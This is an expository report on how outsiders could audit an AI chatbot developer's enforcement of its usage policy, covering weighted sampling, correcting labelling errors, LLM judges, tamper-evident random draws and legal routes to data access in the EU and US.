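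Pinterest, the image-sharing site, uses a finer version of this method on itself. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it draws a sample every day. The chance of selecting an item is proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score from the company's safety models. A language model then labels the sampled items, and the calculation divides each result by the item's chance of selection:

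Prevalence = Σ (views × label / chance of selection) / Σ (views / chance of selection)

The label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. In an audit of chats, "views" would be 1 for every chat. The risk score affects only which items Pinterest checks, not how it labels them, and items without a score can still be selected. In three policy areas, using the score made the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times as high.

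Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the score made the confidence interval 46% narrower, but using its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few unlikely selections then carried very large weights. When the researchers made the score less accurate, the intervals widened but the estimates stayed correct on average.

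This last result is useful for an outside audit, because the developer would supply the scores. Poor scores would make the audit less precise, but they would not systematically favour the developer as long as every interaction had a known chance of selection. (Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence figures for sensitive policies confidential.)

### How it worked on Reddit

Outsiders have already measured missed violations this way. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, studied 97 of the most popular communities on Reddit, a discussion site with volunteer moderators. Each community has its own rules, so the researchers used eight norms that nearly all the communities enforce, such as bans on personal attacks and bigotry.

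The researchers trained 97 classifiers, each on the comments that one community's moderators had removed. A comment counted as flagged if at least 80 of the classifiers would have removed it. They ran the classifiers on 485,000 random comments from 2016–17 that were still online, and paid annotators read 32 of the flagged comments from each community. About one in five flagged comments broke a norm. One researcher also read a sample of unflagged comments and found that about 1% broke a norm.

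In one run of the calculation for the community r/videos, the classifiers flagged 25% of the comments:

25% × 20% + 75% × 1% = 5.75%

The unflagged comments account for 0.75 points of that total, or about one violation in eight, even though Park and colleagues deliberately set a low threshold for flagging.

To find the margin of error, they used a bootstrap. They repeated the whole calculation 1,000 times, each time redrawing the comments and labels at random from those they had, to see how much the results varied. They estimated that 6.25% of the comments that stayed online in 2016–17 broke a norm (95% interval 5.36% to 7.13%). For three weeks in December 2020, the figure was 4.28% (2.50% to 6.26%). The second interval is wider partly because they had only eight labelled comments per community.

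Park and colleagues also had annotators read a sample of the comments that moderators had removed, which let them calculate an enforcement rate. Moderators had removed 4.86% of the violations in the first period and 10.54% in the second.

The weakest part of the estimate is the 1% violation rate for unflagged comments. The paper gives the sample size as 400 comments in one place and 1,000 in another. If four of 400 comments were violations, the true share could be from 0.3% to 2.5%. Some communities also allow content that breaks one of the eight norms, so moderators may have left some of these comments up on purpose. Still, the removal rates are so low that neither problem is likely to change the conclusion that moderators missed most violations.

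### False alarms do more damage than missed violations

The calculations for Twitter and for the million chats assume that every label is correct. In practice, readers miss some violations and label some harmless interactions as violations. Their *sensitivity* is the share of real violations they label as violations, and their *specificity* is the share of harmless interactions they label as harmless.

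A sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5% sound excellent. But at a prevalence of 0.29%, they produce the following result for 100,000 interactions, if the developer acts on 60% of real violations and 1% of everything else:

| | Real violations | Harmless interactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All interactions | 290 | 99,710 | 100,000 |
| Labelled as violations | 261 | 499 | 760 |
| Labelled as violations and acted on | 157 | 5 | 162 |

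Only about a third of the labelled violations are real, so the audit would report an enforcement rate of 162/760, or about 21%, when the true rate is 60%. It would also report a prevalence of 0.76%, more than two and a half times the true figure.

Nearly all of this error comes from false alarms. With a specificity of 99.95%, the audit would report 51%. Missing a tenth of the violations doesn't change the enforcement rate if the developer acted on the missed ones as often as on the others. False alarms also distort estimates of prevalence. Dobi and colleagues point out that when one item in 1,000 breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means that about half of the detected violations are false.

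Missed violations distort the enforcement rate if the auditors and the developer tend to miss the same ones, which is likely if both use similar language models. If the developer had acted on 60% of violations, and the auditors found 90% of those but only half of the others, they would report an enforcement rate of 73%, even with no false alarms.

### Correcting the figures or reading again

If the auditors know their error rates, they can correct the prevalence with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

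True prevalence = (measured prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0076 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1), or 0.29%. The auditors can also correct the enforcement rate by applying the formula again to only the interactions the developer acted on. There were 1,171 of these, and the auditors labelled 162 as violations. The corrected number is 174, which is 60% of the corrected total of 290. This assumes that the auditors make mistakes equally often whether or not the developer acted.

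Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction whenever a language model does the labelling. People label some of the same items to estimate the two error rates. The paper also provides a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about those rates, and a method for deciding how many items of each kind people should label.

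When violations are rare, though, the correction requires a very precise estimate of specificity. If the true specificity were 99.4% instead of 99.5%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.18%, and at 99.6% it would be 0.40%. At 99.2%, the formula gives a negative number. Measuring specificity to within 0.1 percentage points would require labelling about 19,000 harmless interactions.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports such a failure. On one dataset, the estimate of specificity depended on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

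*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses the formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, as a warning sign. When it is close to zero, the corrected figure becomes very unstable. In the example the denominator is 0.895, well above zero, but the correction is still fragile because violations are so rare.

Fiedler also warns against measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them elsewhere. When the language model Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better. An auditor who compares two developers, or the same chatbot before and after an update, should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately for each developer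 or version.

A second human review usually takes less work than a better correction. In the example, someone would reread the 760 labelled violations instead of labelling 19,000 harmless chats. If the reviewer kept every real violation and wrongly kept 5% of the false alarms, 286 labelled violations would remain. The measured enforcement rate would then be 55%, much closer to the true 60% than the original 21% was.

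Tonneau's second look at the tweets labelled as hateful did the same for the Twitter audit. This matters for the main result because neutral tweets mislabelled as hateful would have made Twitter's treatment of hateful tweets look more like its treatment of other tweets.

Rereading flagged interactions can't recover violations that every first reader missed. To check for such misses, Tonneau and colleagues mixed four known positives, two of them hateful, into each batch of 2,500 tweets. An annotator who missed any had to redo the whole batch. This catches careless readers, but the planted examples may be easier to recognise than the hard cases in the real data. Auditors can also reread a random sample of the interactions the first readers called harmless.

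### Letting a language model do the reading

An LLM judge could read a million chats cheaply. Dobi and colleagues report that at Pinterest, LLM labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human review and produces decisions of comparable quality. Pinterest checks each labelling set-up against the majority vote of three people before relying on it. Afterwards, people label a random part of the daily sample.

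Other evidence is less encouraging. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether AI agents follow policies, two authors labelled 208 cases and disagreed on one. They found violations in 20% of the cases, while the LLM judge reported violations in 77%. The judge missed four real violations but raised 121 false alarms. On one critical policy, every violation it reported was false. GPT-5.1 also tended to raise false alarms on the Twitter data.

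*EUDAIMONIA* found much better agreement. Its judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, almost as often as the humans agreed with one another (88.9%). But a judge with that level of agreement could easily raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, which would be enough to ruin an audit. The test had only 90 items, far too few to measure such a low rate.

A judge's reliability also depends on the rule. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than at assessing advice in regulated fields such as finance. Judges also often disagreed about the same text. Usage policies cover both kinds of content, so auditors need to measure a judge's error rate for each rule. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) also found high disagreement among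 five language models that labelled replies about drugs and weapons, though those models are now old.

### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Auditors don't have to choose between a model's labels and human ones. Prediction-powered inference uses the model's labels for a large set and corrects them with a small random sample that people have also labelled:

Estimate = model's rate in the large set + (human rate − model's rate) in the small sample

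For example, a judge with the error rates above labels a million chats and flags 0.76% of them as violations. People read a random 10,000 of those chats and find violations in 0.29%, while the judge flagged 0.76% of the same 10,000. The corrected estimate is 0.76% + (0.29% − 0.76%) = 0.29%. In the test cases in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), confidence intervals based on a model's labels without such a correction missed the true value every time.

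The corrected estimate is right on average, but it isn't necessarily more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. The 10,000 human labels alone give a margin of about 0.11 percentage points, while the formula above gives 0.14 because the judge's many false alarms add noise. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the model's labels by a number, usually between 0 and 1, chosen to make the interval as narrow as possible. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed multiplier, however biased the model is. In this example the best multiplier is about 0.34, which reduces the margin to 0.09, about the same improvement as adding 4,400 human labels.

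Choosing carefully which chats people read helps more. If they read 2,000 of the chats that the judge labelled as violations and 8,000 of the others, and weight the results as before, the margin falls to roughly 0.04 points. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) uses the model's stated confidence in each label to have people read more of the items it is likely to have got wrong. The weights keep the estimate correct even if the model's confidence is misplaced.

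An auditor might also want to stop reading as soon as the result looks precise enough. Ordinary confidence intervals aren't reliable if the decision to stop depends on the results so far. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) provides intervals that remain valid whenever the auditor stops, and a way to choose the labels that people most need to check.

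All of these methods treat the human label as the truth, which is a problem when people disagree about what the rule means.

### Who decides what the rule means

The usual measures of agreement, such as kappa, allow for the agreement one would expect by chance:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When violations are rare, two people can agree on almost all chats but still disagree about which ones are violations. If each marks 0.3% of the chats as violations and only half of those are the same chats, they agree on 99.7% of all chats, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.5. For scams in the Twitter audit, raw agreement was above 97%, while kappa averaged only 0.25 across languages.

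The Twitter annotators all had training and a codebook, but their kappa for labelling tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral was 0.50 overall, ranging from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish. Tonneau's review made the labels more consistent, but it left one researcher to make the final decision on what counted as hate in eight languages.

Agreement can depend heavily on how a request is worded. In the GPT Store study by Rodriguez and colleagues, three of the authors labelled 30 prompts and the replies to them. Half the prompts were direct requests and half were disguised, for example as fiction. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure of agreement, was 0.826 for the direct requests and 0.126 for the disguised ones. Thirty items are too few for precise figures, but the gap is large.

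Rodriguez and colleagues could leave the disguised prompts out of their main study because they had written them themselves. An auditor of real chats can't drop the ambiguous ones without changing what the enforcement rate describes, since some users disguise their requests to get past the rules. A better approach is to label these chats as unclear and report two rates. If the developer acted on 180 of 300 clear violations and 20 of 100 unclear ones, its enforcement rate is 60% for the clear violations alone and 50% with the unclear ones included.

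The developer may also read its policy differently from the auditors, as Twitter did when it said that it acted only on repeated hateful comments. The auditors can find out how much this matters by having the developer's staff label the same sample. The staff should not see the auditors' labels or know what the enforcement team did in each case, because they might then defend the company's earlier decisions. They should label the chats only after the last account check, so that nobody can act on the chats before then. The sample should include plenty of chats that the auditors consider harmless, or the staff could guess that most of it breaks the rules.

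The results might look like this:

| Who called it a violation | Chats | Drew action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| Auditors only | 80 | 5 | 6% |
| Developer only | 20 | 10 | 50% |

The enforcement rate is 48% (95 of 200) by the auditors' reading and 71% (100 of 140) by the developer's. These figures are unweighted for simplicity. The developer took no action on 30 chats that both called violations, and these are failures by its own standard. The 80 chats that only the auditors called violations point to a different problem, which is that the developer seems to allow things its published policy appears to forbid.

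A developer could improve its rate by labelling as few violations as possible. But for each disputed chat, it would then have to state that its policy permits what the user did, and the auditors could publish descriptions of these chats without identifying the users.

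## What access an auditor needs and how it could be obtained

No formula can rescue an audit that starts from a skewed sample or a false record of what the developer did. To rule out both, an auditor needs seven things:

- a complete list of interactions across all apps, developer interfaces and languages
- a random draw from that list, which the auditor controls
- a period that the developer doesn't know in advance
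- records that last until the follow-up is finished
- the enforcement history of every sampled account
- freedom to publish
- independence from the developer's money and goodwill

### How an audit fails without them

An incomplete list can mislead everyone, including the company. In 2020 Facebook gave academics a huge data set on how people shared links. In September 2021 it admitted that the data left out about half of its American users, because it had included only people whose political leanings it could estimate. A researcher at the University of Urbino had noticed that the data didn't match a report Facebook had published. Facebook called the omission an error, which is plausible, but by then researchers had used the data for more than a year. A chatbot developer could just as easily leave out API conversations or temporary chats by mistake.

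The developer shouldn't choose the chats either, because even well-meaning staff asked to pick 10,000 typical conversations may well skip the ones that are slow to retrieve or embarrassing to hand over. Advance notice is also a problem. A developer that knows March is the audit month can hire extra reviewers for March, and the audit will then overstate enforcement during the rest of the year.

Because violations are so rare, a few missing records can make the enforcement rate very uncertain. Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 chats, finds 100 violations and learns that the developer acted on 60 of them. Another 50 of the sampled chats (0.5%) no longer exist. The enforcement rate would be 40% (60 of 150) if all 50 were violations that the developer ignored, and 73% (110 of 150) if all 50 were violations it acted on. Both cases are extreme, but the auditor can't assume that the missing chats resemble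 the rest of the sample.

Without the enforcement history of each account, the auditor sees refusals but no warnings or bans.

Auditors need a written guarantee that they can publish freely before they begin work, or the public may see only the flattering audits. Marsh writes that researchers who want data through Meta's official tool must accept burdensome rules, some of which make it hard to report the violations they find. Meta gave more freedom to the academics who studied its role in the 2020 American election, agreeing to object to their papers only on privacy or legal grounds. Michael Wagner, the project's outside observer, still described the arrangement as "independence by permission", because the academics depended on Meta for the data and for knowing what data existed.

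Payment is another weak point, because an auditor who hopes the developer will renew the contract next year has a reason to be lenient. The developer could instead pay a fixed fee into a fund, and a regulator or foundation could choose the auditor.

### Access that depends on goodwill

In January 2021 Twitter gave academics free access to its full archive of public tweets. Tonneau and colleagues credit the open data access of that period with making large outside audits possible. They checked which tweets in their sample were still online in February 2023, the month Twitter announced it would end free API access. Twitter closed the academic programme soon afterwards, and large-scale access reportedly cost at least $42,000 a month. A team starting a year later could hardly have afforded to collect the same sample.

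X also sued CCDH in July 2023, claiming that the group had broken X's terms by collecting posts automatically and had used another company's database without permission. X sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X had sued to punish CCDH for its criticism, and X appealed. CCDH had to defend itself for eight months before the dismissal, and a small university team might prefer not to publish rather than risk the same.

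In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine records of how OpenAI's own agents had behaved and reasoned during a security test. METR published its findings in August, which shows that outsiders can read a developer's raw records and report on them within weeks. But these records came from agents in a test, so protecting customers' privacy was much easier than it would be with chats. OpenAI also chose to give METR this access and could refuse the next request.

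### A draw that neither side can steer

The developer can run the draw on its own servers without being able to influence it. The method uses a hash, which is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single letter in the file changes the code completely.

1. Each day, the developer numbers all its interactions and calculates a hash of each one. It does the same for that day's entries in its enforcement log. It combines these into a single hash and sends it to the auditor, together with the list of numbers but none of the text.
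2. Within the next month, while the chats still exist, the auditor picks a past day or week and announces a seed, a random number that the developer could not have known beforehand. So that nobody can accuse the auditor of choosing a convenient seed, the two sides can combine it with the next lottery draw.
3. The developer's software joins the seed to each interaction's number, hashes the result, and selects the 10,000 interactions with the lowest values. The auditor repeats the calculation from the list and knows which ones to expect.
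4. The developer freezes copies of these interactions. The auditor's software checks on the developer's servers that each copy matches the hash from step 1.
5. The developer attaches each account's enforcement history, replaces the account name with a code, and removes other identifying details. It adds to the history after 30, 90 and 150 days.

The order matters. If the developer knew the seed before it sent the daily hash, it could rewrite or delete the worst of the selected chats first. The hash also has to cover the enforcement log, because otherwise the developer could add a backdated warning once it knew which accounts were in the sample. (The usual way of combining the hashes, called a Merkle tree, lets the auditor check one chat without seeing the rest. The developer mixes random characters into each chat before hashing it, so that nobody can guess a short message from its code.)

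If a user deletes a chat before the draw, its number stays on the list, so the auditor can report how many chats are missing.

A hash shows that nobody has changed the list, but not that the list was complete. To test this, auditors can hold some conversations of their own through ordinary accounts and see whether they turn up. If the developer leaves out a share *f* of all interactions at random, the chance that *k* planted conversations all appear is:

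(1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 5% of the traffic is missing from the developer's list of conversations, the chance that 60 planted conversations all appear on it is about 4.6%. An auditor who finds all 60 can therefore be fairly sure that less than 5% is missing. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 planted conversations. The result holds only for traffic like the planted conversations, so the auditor needs a separate set for each app, interface and major language, and some of the conversations should break the rules. For the API, the auditor can also compare the list with the amount of text the developer billed its customers for.

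A developer could still write false records from the first day, but it would have to do so before anyone knew which chats the auditor would read. It would therefore need to falsify records on a large scale and trust many employees to keep quiet.

### Reading in a secure room

Statistical offices have a well-tested way to handle a similar problem. The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers work with confidential records in secure data centres, and its staff check the results before researchers can take them out. Auditors could read chats on computers without an internet connection, leave their phones outside, and take away only counts and short descriptions that identify nobody.

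The developer should be able to check this material for personal details and for anything that would help people evade its filters. It should have a fixed time to do so, perhaps 30 days, and no say over the conclusions. If the developer and the auditor disagree about a passage, somebody outside both organisations should decide.

Auditors could reduce the number of chats that people read by running an LLM judge inside the developer's systems and reading only the sample needed to correct its errors. The judge should be the auditors' own, because one supplied by the developer would probably miss the same violations as the developer's classifiers.

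### What stays out of reach

When people use a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, the developer has no log to sample. An auditor could sample the records of a large company that hosts such models, but that would show how the host applies its own rules rather than the developer's. For copies on private computers, there is no list of interactions to sample from. Anyone with a serious reason to avoid detection can switch to one of these copies, so better enforcement on ChatGPT or Claude might move some misuse where nobody can count it.

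A later audit also can't include chats that the developer never stores, such as those under zero-retention contracts. If the contracts allow it, the developer could run a judge while it processes these requests and keep only the totals. Nobody could check the judge's decisions afterwards, so the audit should report these totals separately. Some companies also buy access to a model through a cloud provider, which may hold the records instead of the developer. Every audit should state what share of the model's total use its list covers.

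### European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to providing a legal right to sample interactions. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The designation brings extra duties, which do not yet apply as of December 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with them, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

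It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the rules will cover. The designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, but many conversations never search the web. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) concludes that the designation covers ChatGPT's retrieval function but not its chat function. However, OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", and *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says there is a case for counting the chat function as one. If it doesn't count, a request for malware that ChatGPT answers without searching could fall outside the rules.

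The new duties include a yearly independent audit, which OpenAI will have to pay for. The auditor must check whether OpenAI is diligent, objective and proportionate in enforcing its own terms, as the Act requires. This is very close to checking whether a usage policy is enforced. The auditor may test samples of real decisions, but the Act doesn't require a random sample of all interactions, so an auditor could examine how OpenAI handled the cases it found without looking for those it missed. If the process follows the timetable of the first designated platforms, the first audit of ChatGPT would be finished around January 2028.

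Researchers have a better chance of obtaining a sample themselves, and the procedure in Article 40(4) would suit a log audit well. It lets "vetted" researchers request non-public data through a national regulator, which for OpenAI will be the Irish one. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. The Commission's detailed rules give archives of moderated content and accounts as examples of what researchers may request, and provide for secure environments in which to study the data.

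The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to minors, and a company can ask the regulator to change a request that endangers trade secrets or security. A study of fraud or sexual images of children should qualify more easily than a study of student essays. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the watchdog AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

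More people can use Article 40(12), including researchers at nonprofits, but it covers only publicly accessible data. ChatGPT has little such data beyond custom chatbots and shared links. The provision is more useful for studying Grok's public replies, but X has been reluctant to cooperate. In June 2025, AlgorithmWatch applied to X for data on tools that undress people in photos. X replied that the project had not shown a link to systemic risks in the EU, and Marsh notes that many other applicants received the same text. AlgorithmWatch complained in July and later sent emails, but got no answer.

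In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. The fine shows that researchers' right to this data has some force. But the Commission opened the case in December 2023, and a researcher who needs chats that a company deletes after 30 days can't wait two years.

Other developers may never reach the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU at which the Act's strictest duties apply. For Anthropic, that threshold would apply to the parts of Claude.ai that it treats as covered by the Act.

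### The Federal Trade Commission

American law gives researchers no general right of access, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. A developer that promised to ban everyone who asked for weapons, but knowingly let most of them keep their accounts, could face FTC action. Vague promises, such as OpenAI's list of actions it "may take", are much less legally risky because they are hard to prove false.

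The FTC is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) first reported its demands in mid-October, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. A person familiar with the case told Axios that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for marketing materials, details of privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*). Later that month, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

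None of these reports mentions samples of users' conversations. The FTC could probably ask for some, since it can compel companies to produce records, and it has experts who could analyse them. But it generally keeps such records confidential, so the public might learn the result only if the case led to a lawsuit or settlement.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how the companies monitor and enforce compliance with their own rules. There, too, the FTC asked for explanations and not for a random sample of interactions.

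A settlement can require outside assessments for many years, but these are only as good as the test they apply, and checking that a company has controls is much easier than finding out what they miss. A 2012 settlement required Facebook to have its privacy programme assessed every two years. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC concluded that the controls were working effectively, although during the period it examined, Facebook had learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica held data on millions of Facebook users without their permission.

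### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also forbids them to make materially false statements about whether they follow that framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes a similar approach. As passed, both laws rely on documents and incident reports, and neither gives outsiders a right to sample conversations.

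A state law that required more might conflict with the First Amendment. In 2022 California passed a law, AB 587, that required large social networks to report twice a year how they defined categories such as hate speech and how many posts they had acted on in each. X sued, and in 2024 a federal appeals court found that these parts of the law probably violated the company's freedom of speech. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce them. The court objected to forcing a company to state its views on contested categories. A law that required developers to open their logs to an auditor, and left the labelling to the auditor, might avoid that objection, but no court has ruled on this.

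### The auditors promised to the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports.

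The external auditor is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*. The controls concern what the models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and whether the models break into systems on their own. A few rules in a usage policy cover the same ground, so an auditor checking whether detection works could reasonably ask to see how the developer handled real requests about nerve agents. The published text doesn't oblige the company to agree, and it doesn't mention fraud, harassment or cheating at school.

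The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that in early December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December "to monitor model safety" and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The standards are due a month after the hiring deadline, so at first it may be unclear what the auditor should check the companies against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

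The Accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. Each company picks its own auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's board. The signatories wrote that the four layers should give the public confidence, but the reported terms do not require anyone to publish the results. The signatories also acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

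The FTC might be able to enforce these promises to some extent, because it has long treated broken public commitments as deception. Ruberry (2026) reported in October, in *Trump unveils AI task force*, that the FTC's chairman also helps lead the White House task force on AI. The chairman therefore helps oversee both a cooperative programme with the companies and an investigation of two of them. That could make the promises easier to enforce, or it could make the FTC reluctant to discredit a programme it helps run.

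*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, goes further than the Accord. It calls for outside auditors with deep and secure access to information that developers don't publish. It describes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The proposal is mainly about companies' safety and security practices, but a hashed log and a random draw would suit its stricter levels.

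The quickest way to get this access may be through the contracts that the six companies have to sign by 31 December. A developer could use its contract to give the auditor a monthly random sample of interactions, each account's enforcement history and the right to publish the rates. The developer would still choose and pay its own auditor, but an outsider could for the first time count the violations the company had missed.
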